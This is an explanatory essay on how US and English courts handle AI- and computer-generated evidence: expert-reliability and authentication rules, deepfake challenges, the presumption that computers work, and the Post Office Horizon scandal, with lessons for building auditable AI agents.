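# AI-Generated Analysis as Evidence: What Courts Require and What It Means for Auditable AI

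## How courts decide whether to hear a machine's analysis

Machine-generated evidence is a computer-generated finding that one side in a court case wants the judge or jury to rely on. Examples include a DNA program's estimate of whose genetic material is on a gun and a facial recognition match. A newer source is the AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. American courts have decided most of the cases about such evidence, largely using rules written with human witnesses in mind.

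Those rules matter to engineers as well as lawyers. A party that wants a court to hear a machine's conclusion may have to show where it came from and why the court should trust it, and the party can only do so with the records that the system's makers and users kept. It is less clear whether this pressure reaches developers and leads them to build AI agents whose work outsiders can check.

### Admissibility and weight

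The judge decides whether the jury may consider a piece of evidence (its admissibility), and the jury then decides how much to believe it (its weight). The party offering the evidence is the proponent, and the other side is the opponent.

It can matter a great deal whether a court treats an objection as going to admissibility or to weight. Suppose the opponent objects that nobody ever tested a program on cases like this one. If the objection goes to admissibility, the proponent has to answer it before the jury hears the program's result, and the court may exclude that result altogether. If it goes to weight, the jury hears the result, and the opponent has to challenge it through cross-examination and rival witnesses.

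Under Rule 104(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible and may consider almost any information, including material the jury could not lawfully see. The rule does not specify how sure the judge must be. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, calls this omission a failing. The Supreme Court had already set the standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), which requires the party offering the evidence to prove the necessary facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft* (2026) would add that standard to the rule, and the public can comment until February 15, 2027.

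Judges apply an easier test to some questions, asking only whether a reasonable jury could find the fact to be true. Authentication, which means showing that an item is what its proponent says it is, is traditionally one of these questions. A party can therefore prove that a printout came from a certain program and still fail to get it admitted, because the program's reliability is a separate question with a stricter test.

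Judges must decide whether to admit expert testimony even when they find the subject too hard. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (National Academies, 2025), a chapter of the reference manual for federal judges, describes a case in which a trial judge held a full hearing on two scientific witnesses, claimed not to know enough to exclude them, and let both testify before the jury. The appeals court held that this was an abuse of discretion. In trials without a jury, some appeals courts let the judge screen experts less strictly, reasoning that a judge who will also decide the facts is "keeping the gate only for himself", though at least one other court has been skeptical of that.

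### From Frye to Rule 702

For most of the twentieth century, courts screened scientific evidence under *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision in which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Under *Frye*, a judge could decide largely by how many scientists in the relevant field accepted a method, and some state courts still work this way. The test is hard for new methods to pass. A well-tested system released last year might fail simply because the field has not had time to accept it.

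The Supreme Court dropped general acceptance as the sole federal test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. Federal judges now had to act as gatekeepers and decide for themselves whether a scientific expert's method was reliable. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn them into "amateur scientists". To help them, the majority listed five factors:

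- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could test it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people use it
- how widely the scientific community accepts it

For software, testing and error rate mostly depend on a validation study, which tries the method on cases with known answers. The factors are a guide, so a court can still admit a method that fails one of them. Two later decisions developed the standard. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court upheld the exclusion of experts who blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals. The experts had relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer, and the Court found too wide a gap between the data and their opinion for their own word to close. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's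 duty to screen testimony from scientists to every kind of expert. The expert in that case had analyzed a tire failure using a four-factor test that no other expert in the field supported.

Rule 702 now carries these decisions in its text. Under the version in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness with suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give an opinion if the proponent shows the court that, more likely than not:

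- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on enough facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Requirements (b), (c) and (d) cover different things, and experts fail them in different ways. In one case that the National Academies describe, two experts had too little data. They attributed a man's cancer to asbestos on his father's work clothes without any information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work. In another, a specialist in testing building materials for asbestos used the same high-temperature test on human lung tissue. He had never done this before the lawsuit, and people who test tissue do not do it. The test may have worked well on building materials, but a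 method's record in one job does not carry over to another without some supporting evidence, which clearly matters for general-purpose AI.

The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 put the "more likely than not" burden into the rule's text because many courts had been treating whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method properly as questions of weight for the jury. The drafters called those rulings incorrect. The amendment also reworded paragraph (d) to address experts who claim more than a sound method can support. One expert, for example, testified to the precise location of a defendant's phone when the technology could place it only within a general area.

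A judge can admit expert testimony without deciding whether the expert is right. The committee's notes in the U.S. Code quote an appeals court's statement that the requirement of reliability is "lower than the merits standard of correctness". Two experts with opposite conclusions can both be allowed to testify. The notes also describe the rejection of expert testimony as the exception rather than the rule. A judge need not make any finding of reliability unless somebody objects, so a weak analysis that the other side fails to challenge can go straight to the jury.

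### Three routes into a case

How much of this applies to a machine's analysis depends on how the analysis arrives.

A machine's analysis may reach the court through a testifying expert, such as an engineer or accountant who used the software to help form an opinion. Rule 702 clearly applies, and the judge can examine the software as part of the expert's method. Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on that kind of material, but the proponent must still show that the resulting opinion is reliable.

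A party may also offer the output without an expert, either as a document on its own or through a lay witness, who testifies as an ordinary person. The law here is much less settled. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition result offered through someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, and this witness is not an expert. Lay opinion is normally limited to everyday reasoning. A lay witness may say that a stain looked like blood, but needs expert qualifications to say that bruising around the eyes indicates a skull injury. That limit fits badly here because someone who repeats a program's answer is hardly reasoning at all.

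The rule against hearsay does not clearly fill the gap. It generally bars a person's out-of-court statements when they are offered to prove that what they assert is true, and software is not a person. Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Furman's committee drafted a new Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's requirements to such output, but in May 2026 it held the draft back for further study.

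Parties also use software in discovery, the stage before trial when they must hand over relevant documents and information. Large cases involve far more files than lawyers can read, so parties use trained software to decide which ones are relevant, a practice called technology-assisted review. **Discovery rules govern this use, not evidence rules**, because nobody offers the software's decisions to the jury as proof. If the other side complains, the court asks whether the search was reasonable and proportionate to the case, and it need not apply Rule 702. The documents that the software finds must still satisfy the evidence rules if a party wants to use them at trial. A ruling that lets a party search its files with a program is therefore poor authority for putting that program's conclusions before a jury.

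In all three situations, everyone agrees that a machine produced the analysis. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) separates this acknowledged AI evidence from suspected deepfakes, where one side presents a recording as genuine and the other calls it an AI fabrication. Deepfake disputes are about whether the item is authentic, while the harder question with acknowledged evidence is usually whether the analysis is sound.

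### Provenance, reproducibility and auditability

Three properties of an output are relevant to that question. Rule 702 does not mention them by name, but each helps a proponent show what data a system used, what method it followed and whether it followed that method properly in the case at hand. People often confuse the three, but an output can have any one without the other two.

Provenance is the documented origin and history of an output: the inputs, the system and its version, the time, and how the result was handled afterwards. If a company keeps the exact question an employee typed into a chatbot, the model version, the time and an untouched copy of the answer, that answer has excellent provenance. But the chatbot may answer differently if asked again, and perhaps nobody can trace how it produced the first answer.

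A process is reproducible if repeating it gives the same result, or one within a stated range. A credit-scoring program that returns 640 every time anyone feeds it a particular customer's file is reproducible. But if the vendor keeps the program's workings secret, outsiders cannot examine how it reaches that score. If the score sheet in the court's file has no date, version number or customer name, its provenance is missing too.

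A system is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct and test how it reached a result. An AI agent might record every figure it selected and every calculation it made, so that an accountant could check them line by line and find any mistake. A second run might still select different figures and reach a different total. The records also might not show who supplied the figures or whether somebody had altered them first, and checking the arithmetic is of limited use when the figures themselves are suspect. A good audit trail, the time-ordered record of what a system received, did and produced, therefore usually includes a good deal about the data's provenance, meaning its origin and any changes made to it.

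### The ledger report

Suppose that prosecutors accuse a company of inflating its sales, and the company's lawyers give an AI agent three years of accounting records. Overnight, the agent opens files, writes small programs to search for odd entries, follows up on some and sets others aside, and writes a report concluding that no fraud occurred. Such a case is plausible. The law firm Steptoe has described a similar hypothetical, in which a fraud defendant offers an AI-produced forensic accounting report to show that the government's theory does not fit the data.

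A forensic accountant could adopt the report's analysis and testify as an expert. The finance manager who requested it could instead bring the printout to court, knowing nothing about how the agent works. Or the lawyers might use the agent only to choose which ledgers and emails to hand over in discovery, in which case its conclusions about fraud would never be evidence.

If the company wants the jury to see the report, a court that took reliability seriously would ask many questions. Several match the considerations that Furman and his committee listed in their note to draft Rule 707.

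- Did the agent that the company names produce this report from the company's actual ledgers, and has anyone changed either one since?
- Were the ledgers enough to go on, or would a careful accountant also have wanted bank statements, contracts and emails?
- Has anyone tested the agent on books that contained known frauds, and how many did it miss? How similar were those books to these?
- Did the agent follow the same method here as in the tests, and why did it set some entries aside?
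- Would a second run on the same ledgers reach the same conclusion?
- What records did the agent keep and what did it delete, and can the prosecution's accountant trace the conclusion back to particular entries?
- Does the work support the statement that no fraud occurred, or only that the agent found no sign of the kinds of fraud it looked for?
- Whom can the prosecution cross-examine about any of this?

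## Proving where a machine's output came from

Proving that the company's agent produced the ledger report is a matter of authentication, and the federal standard is easy to meet. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the agent produced it. A judge who doubts this may still leave the question to the jury.

What the proponent has to show depends largely on what it says the item is. If a company describes a printout as the report its agent wrote on a certain night, it has to connect the printout to that agent and that night. It does not have to show at this stage that the report is correct. Courts often overlook this distinction when the item came from a machine, partly because of how one of the rules is worded.

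Rule 901(b) gives examples of how to authenticate an item. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as the employee who ran the program and recognizes the printout. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the proponent can authenticate the output of a machine or other system by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

Since 2017, two further provisions have let parties authenticate electronic evidence without a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Under both, a qualified person signs a certificate stating what a witness would otherwise testify, and the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect the material. The certificate does not establish that the output is correct. Furman and his committee say in their note to draft Rule 707 that a Rule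 902(13) certificate is not enough to admit AI output that is equivalent to expert testimony.

### Copying a phone

Rule 902(14) requires "a process of digital identification", which usually means comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. One common algorithm, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Capitalizing the word "hello" changes its SHA-256 hash from one beginning 2cf24dba to one beginning 185f8db3.

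Suppose that police seize a suspect's phone and prosecutors want to use the messages on it. A typical examination would go like this:

1. The examiner cuts the phone off from all networks, so that nobody can erase it remotely, and writes down its serial number and the time.
2. Extraction software copies the phone's data into a file.
3. The software computes the file's hash, and the examiner records it.
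4. The examiner puts the file away and works on a duplicate.
5. Before trial, somebody computes the hash of the file that the prosecutors plan to offer. If it matches the recorded hash, a qualified person can certify the copy.

Matching SHA-256 hashes show that two files are identical in every bit, because the chance that different files would share a hash by accident is negligible. Some forensic reports still use MD5, an older algorithm for which people can deliberately create two different files with the same hash.

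A hash usually cannot match the court's copy to the phone itself, because a phone that is switched on keeps changing its own data, if only by updating its clock and logs. A second extraction will normally have a different hash from the first. The hash links the court's copy to the examiner's first extraction, and the examiner has to link that extraction to the phone through notes and testimony. A computer's hard drive is easier to match, because the examiner can block any writing to it and hash both the drive and the copy.

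A match also proves nothing about what happened before the examiner computed the first hash. Somebody other than the owner may have typed the messages, and a fabricated video saved on the phone will still produce a matching hash when copied. The hash doesn't show that the software extracted everything, or that it correctly turned the phone's raw databases into readable messages with the right names and times.

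The same limits apply to the ledger report. If the company hashed the report on the night the agent finished it and kept that hash somewhere safe, a match would show that nobody had edited the text since. A hash computed on the eve of trial would only show that nobody had edited it since the day before. Linking the hashes of an agent's log entries can also protect the order of its steps, but it can't show whether those steps were correct.

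### Accuracy in an authentication rule

Rule 901(b)(9) gets less use than its wording might suggest. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, searched the two main legal databases for every federal opinion that discussed authentication under the rule between January 1, 2020 and April 1, 2026, and found 19. The court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them, and the proponent had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two. More often, the court mentioned the rule as one possible way to authenticate the evidence, or the opponent complained that the proponent should have used it. Thirteen of the opinions also discussed the simpler alternative, testimony from a witness with knowledge.

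Nineteen opinions in more than six years is a small sample, and a skewed one. When nobody contests a machine's record, the judge has no reason to write an opinion about it. The sample is better evidence of how judges reason when a dispute does arise, and there the essay found several of them treating accuracy as part of authenticity:

- A federal court in Louisiana, considering Google Earth screenshots of a plaintiff's roof, relied on an appeals court's statement that the proponent would have to establish the program's "reliability and accuracy". To authenticate the pictures as Google Earth screenshots, somebody only had to say that they came from Google Earth.
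- A Mississippi court refused to treat movement data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that recorded it.
- In a case about missing mail, a federal appeals court considered whether a witness had shown that an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, was accurate. She did not know how it worked inside. The court held that her testimony about using it was enough.
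- A New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages across the board, because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information.

The Mississippi court followed the text, since Rule 902(13) uses the same "accurate result" wording as Rule 901(b)(9). The New York ruling is harder to classify. It concerned the only evidence in the sample that AI had allegedly helped produce, by decrypting and organizing the messages. Authentication covers objections about the messages' origins, not their reliability. Fordham law professor Daniel Capra, who drafts the committee's proposals as its reporter, has suggested that the court arguably erred by conflating the two.

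This confusion can hurt either side. A proponent with a genuine printout may have it excluded because no engineer vouched for the machine. The opposite error seems more worrying for AI. Authentication has a low standard, so a judge who thinks Rule 901(b)(9) settles accuracy may admit a machine's conclusion on evidence that would fail under Rule 702, the rule for expert testimony.

Evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) for roughly this reason. As the essay recounts his argument, every other example in Rule 901(b) is a way to authenticate a particular item, such as a letter or a recording. Rule 901(b)(9) concerns a system that can generate any number of items, each of which will still need authenticating. He calls it "an apple among oranges" and argues that judges should not use a test meant for simple questions of identity to decide whether a system is valid.

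Capra conceded most of this in an October 2025 memo. He called the provision "problematic" because it conflates authenticity with reliability, but he warned that parties may need it for simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors. The committee agreed that the rule was an odd fit but left it unchanged.

The essay's sample gives that worry little support. None of the 19 opinions involved a scale or a blood pressure monitor, and nearly all concerned phones, computers, GPS units and similar electronics. But such a search would miss cases where nobody contested the scale. The essay offers a better reason to keep Rule 901(b)(9) for now, even if its accuracy check belongs in a different rule. The latest version of draft Rule 707 covers only AI output, so without Rule 901(b)(9), ordinary computer data offered through a lay witness might face no accuracy check.

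### Fabricated recordings

The low standard causes a different problem when one side says a recording is a deepfake. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a suit in Virginia over a settlement agreement, the defendant denied being the speaker on an audio recording and called it a fake. The federal court held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Capra objects, in a memo included in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026), that deepfakes fool people who know the voice.

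In a 2026 California case, a defendant who claimed that AI had altered wiretap recordings asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The judge refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings under Rule 901(b)(9) and that the defendant could make his argument to the jury. New York's highest court, by contrast, voted four to three in February 2026 to exclude videos that appeared to show child sexual abuse. The majority gave little weight to the match between the furniture in the videos and in the real room, because deepfakes often build on real footage. One dissenter complained that any litigant who "cries 'deepfake'" could now force the other side to hire an expert.

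The committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would set up a two-step test for claims that generative AI fabricated an item. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. Saying that deepfakes are easy to make would not be enough. If the challenger succeeded, the proponent would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft applies to certified items too, so a matching hash would not end the dispute. A witness who recognized a voice would not ordinarily be enough to prove authenticity either.

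The first step drew opposite objections at the committee's May 2026 meeting. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could make the showing if good deepfakes are undetectable. Furman suggested that it might be fairly easy, because a defendant could swear that he was not the person in the video. Proponents will need solid provenance for any recording that someone is willing to contest under oath if judges accept a sworn denial, but the second step will seldom matter if judges require technical proof.

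Capra replied to Shapiro that the circumstances around an item, such as the device it came from, can reveal that it is fake. According to commentator Markus Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), Capra has since proposed a list of such signs for the committee's note. The list includes missing metadata (the details a device stores with a file, such as when it was made), inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file, and gaps in the record of who handled it. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight signs concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. Under this approach, a dispute about a fake depends largely on the file's history, and a party who offers a recording but kept poor records is easier to challenge.

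### Fifteen judges

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has held back partly because it has seen few cases. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges at the committee's request. The survey drew 931 responses, a 45% response rate. Only 15 judges reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and 10 of those had seen it happen once.

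Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into one. This suggests that many judges would apply the draft's first step without a new rule. They could not adopt the second step as easily, because it raises the standard of proof above the one in Rule 901(a). Judges who had never faced a challenge were also more likely to favor amending the rules, with 55% in favor compared with five of the 15 who had dealt with one.

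A count of challenges leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. One judge told the researchers about an informant in Texas whose false audiovisual evidence had led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government had the case dismissed without explaining why, and the public learned of the fabrication only later, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Brinsa points out that nobody has established that generative AI made the material, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment without any ruling on its authenticity. The researchers also found signs that some disputes end without a filing or a written decision. The survey did not cover state courts, which hear most family cases.

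The committee returned to the subject on October 15, 2026, opening a meeting in Boston with a panel of deepfake experts. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned of the challenge deepfakes pose to American courts, but noted that few cases had come to light. According to Brinsa, OpenAI policy counsel Shira Anderson told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. She added that no universal check exists because each company has its own system of watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-made media. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from genuine recordings.

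Both panelists work on labeling AI media, so they know the field well but also have a professional interest in labeling as the alternative to detection. Their warning does not seem to have sped up rulemaking. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

### What the company would have to keep

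The existing authentication rules require very little for the ledger report. The finance manager could testify that she gave the agent the company's ledgers, that it wrote a report overnight, and that this is the report. That would normally satisfy Rule 901(a). She would not need to know which version of the model ran, what instructions it received or which files it opened, and Rule 901 does not require the company to have kept that information. A Rule 902(13) certificate would take more work, because a qualified person would have to vouch for the system's accuracy, but the company can avoid that by having the manager testify.

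Draft Rule 901(c) would not change this much. Everyone agrees that an AI wrote the report, so nobody would call it a fake. The draft could matter for the ledgers and emails the agent read, since it covers text and other digital content as well as recordings. If prosecutors produced evidence that someone used generative AI to invent invoices, the company would have to convince the judge that the invoices were genuine, and dated originals and early hashes would help. Any stronger demand for records of the agent's own work has to come from the rules on reliability, and it usually arises only if the prosecutors object.

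## When the law presumes that the computer was right

American rules require the party offering a computer's output to support it, if only with a witness who recognizes the printout or a signed certificate. In a criminal trial in England and Wales, a prosecutor who relies on a computer's output does not normally have to show that the computer was working. The court presumes that it was, unless there is evidence that it may not have been.

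*The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 1997 account of this presumption by the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to English law. Under that account, the prosecution can offer a computer's output without mentioning the state of the machine. The presumption stands unless the defense produces evidence of a fault, in which case the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working properly.

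The defendant doesn't have to prove that the machine failed, but does need enough evidence to raise the question of whether it did. That evidence can be hard to get because it is usually in error logs, engineers' notes and records of software changes, which belong to whoever owns or runs the system. When the owner is also the prosecutor, the defendant has to get the evidence from the opposing side.

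### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 placed the burden on the party offering the computer output. A computer-produced document was inadmissible as evidence of any fact stated in it unless that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document. A written certificate could be enough.

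The Law Commission decided that section 69 served "no useful purpose". It relied partly on a remark by the law professor Colin Tapper that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from mistakes in the data entered. Courts already presumed that speedometers and traffic lights worked, and the Commission saw no reason to treat computers differently. It also knew of no problems in countries without such a rule.

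Parliament had already dropped similar formalities for civil cases in 1995, according to *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, by the barrister Paul Marshall (2020). It repealed section 69 in 1999 without replacing it, which left the judge-made presumption that "mechanical instruments" were in order. The Commission made clear that "mechanical instruments" included computers, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, a 2020 post from London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies.

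The Commission expected courts to apply the presumption so that nobody would be convicted merely for failing to produce evidence of malfunction that the defense "was in no position to adduce". But the repealing Act did not include that safeguard.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run those branches, could be liable under their contracts for missing money. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded that the subpostmaster cover it, and it could also prosecute in its own name. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's article *Technology in disputes* (2025). In many of these cases, the main evidence that anyone had taken money was the shortfall Horizon had calculated.

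Fujitsu kept records that could have been used to test the figure. Support staff described faults and how to deal with them in a Known Error Log, and an archive stored what users had entered at each branch. Subpostmasters had no direct access to either. The Post Office could request the archived data from Fujitsu, but its contract covered only a limited number of requests a year, and in many prosecutions it did not obtain the data.

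Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for material about Horizon's faults and argued that she could not have a fair trial without it. The trial went ahead, and the jury convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

About 550 claimants, with outside funding, had to bring a civil suit, *Bates v Post Office*, to open up the records. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the error log. In December 2019, after experts for both sides had studied Fujitsu's records, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a House of Lords transcript published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, a longtime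 campaigner for the subpostmasters, put the Post Office's spending on defending Horizon at over £100 million of public money. Few criminal defendants could have paid for anything comparable.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants. It found that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability, had failed to investigate or disclose them properly, and had in effect left the accused to prove that no money was missing. The other three appeals failed because the court did not think those prosecutions had depended on Horizon data.

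On 24 May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. The Act did not cover cases brought by the government's benefits department, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. More than two years later, Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported complaints that the department was reviewing these cases too slowly.

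### How much the presumption explains

The repeal of section 69 is less directly linked to the Horizon scandal than campaigners often suggest. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the crowdfunded journalism blog Post Office Scandal, says its author knew of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone had quoted the presumption. The presumption is still relevant, because its main effect is to let prosecutors omit evidence that the computer was working properly, and they can do that without citing it.

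Section 69 probably would not have stopped the prosecutions. Years after its repeal, Fujitsu employees were still giving witness statements that the system had been operating properly, in almost the words of the old section, so Fujitsu would probably have supplied a certificate if the law had required one.

Capture, an older system that branches used in the 1990s while section 69 was still in force, suggests the same conclusion. Beamish told the Lords that the program was wrong and ran from corrupted floppy disks, and that he thought there were fewer than 30 Capture cases. The first was heading to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. If those convictions prove unsafe, section 69 will have failed to prevent them.

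The Post Office's main failure in the criminal cases was one of disclosure. A prosecutor in England has to disclose material that might undermine its case, and the Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had not done so. A complaint in Computer Weekly is that the party without access to Horizon had to say what was wrong with it, while the party with access had no similar responsibility to reveal its faults. That is too generous to the Post Office, which had such a responsibility as prosecutor.

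The presumption made this failure easier to commit and harder to catch. A prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would have had some reason to read the error log. According to *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the lawyers' magazine *Counsel*, the accused had no way to produce evidence to rebut the presumption. They had never seen the log, so they could hardly identify a relevant entry in it.

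### Why neither rule suits complex software

Ladkin, Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas, who all work on software and its safety, reject both the presumption and the rule it replaced, section 69. They argue that nobody could honestly supply what section 69 required. Showing that every operation of a system like Horizon is correct takes mathematical proof, and when they wrote in 2020, developers rarely used such methods outside safety-critical work such as aircraft controls. Even faultless software can malfunction after somebody changes the hardware it runs on.

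It is strange to presume that a computer was "in order" when software has so many defects. Ladkin and colleagues report that most software contains between 1 and 100 defects per 1,000 lines of code, and that only carefully built safety-critical software tends to reach the lower figure. A program of a million lines would therefore have between 1,000 and 100,000 defects. Most of them will not affect a given printout, so the count alone does not discredit the printout.

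Their main target is Tapper's remark that people notice most computer errors at once. They suspect that he was describing clerical systems, not computers in general, and they give several counterexamples:

- Intel's Pentium chip got some arithmetic slightly wrong. Very many people used it, but apparently no outsider noticed until a mathematician added a Pentium machine to his research computers and got different results.
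- A team of NASA specialists spent years of work looking for a software fault that could make Toyota cars accelerate unintentionally, and found none. An expert witness later found one after about three person-years. Toyota disputes that it caused the reported incidents.
- Prosecutors in Wales accused nurses of falsifying patient records in 2012 because the records did not match a hospital computer's. The case collapsed three years later, when a technician employed by the system's manufacturer admitted the cause of the mismatch.

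These bugs are famous partly because they were hard to find, so the list cannot show how common such errors are. It is enough to show that a court cannot safely rely on somebody noticing them. The nurses' case is especially similar to Horizon because the explanation came from the manufacturer's side.

The four accept that the presumption may suit simpler devices. If a breath-testing machine gives a surprising reading, a laboratory can test the driver's blood. Independent inspectors check the safety mechanisms of traffic lights. The Law Commission generalised from such devices to computers, but large accounting systems do not go through similar checks.

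AI adds a difficulty that neither rule addresses. Suppose an English prosecutor offered an AI agent's report on a company's ledgers. The agent's language model could run exactly as its developer built it and still describe an invoice that does not exist. Even proof that the computer was operating properly, let alone a presumption of it, would not establish that the report was right.

### The case against proof every time

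Defenders of the presumption usually argue that criminal courts could not function without it. An objection from April 2024, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, was that almost every prosecution now uses computer evidence and that requiring proof of each system could obstruct prosecutors. This is a good argument against simply bringing back section 69. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) warns that courts could now read the old section to cover text messages, email chains and social media posts.

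Recommendations that IALS published in 2020, at the ministry's request, favored disclosure in stages, a middle course between requiring proof every time and requiring none until the defendant finds a fault. The party relying on a system would first hand over documents that a well-run system should already have, such as its known-error logs, change records and audits. It would have to prove more if those documents were missing or gave cause for concern. This deals with the Horizon problem more directly than a certificate would, because the defendant would see the known-error log.

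Another approach is to vary the scrutiny with the type of system. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), researchers at Northumbria and Leicester universities, proposed this to the ministry in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*. Their scheme has separate tiers for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules, and it would move the burden to the prosecution. An AI agent would presumably belong in the first tier and a breathalyzer in the last.

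### Reform since 2025

The ministry ran its call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI, and excluding what a device merely captures or records. The reform would cover accounting programs like Horizon, fraud-detection software and automated reports from handheld hospital devices, but not messages, photographs, breathalyzer readouts or phone extraction reports.

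The last exclusion looks questionable because extraction software can make its own mistakes. Those mistakes would still reach the jury under the old presumption.

A year later the ministry had not announced a decision, and members of the House of Lords tried to force one. In February 2026, as Parallel Parliament records, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, then withdrew the amendment. On 10 March she proposed a narrower version, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026).

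Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, another veteran of the Horizon campaign, had met the minister, Baroness Levitt, and got the impression that she wanted to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead of a statute. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but said this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how, under any new process, a person harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system".

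The drafting then passed to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, a group of judges and lawyers that writes those rules. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record members discussing the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. They approved a draft for ministers to show to the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft concerned compliance with two existing hearsay provisions, one on business records and the other on machine output that depends on information a person supplied. Both are relevant to a system like Horizon, but better compliance with them would not obviously give a defendant the error log.

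*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), which the committee made on 29 June, did not amend the part on hearsay, where the draft would have gone. In September the ministry was still promising, on its page for the call for evidence, a summary of responses "in due course".

### Australia and India

Arbuthnot told the Lords that other countries are stricter and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". He was relying on a letter from Levitt. According to his summary of the letter, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process. The summary gives each country only a clause, so it is weak evidence of how any of these rules works in practice.

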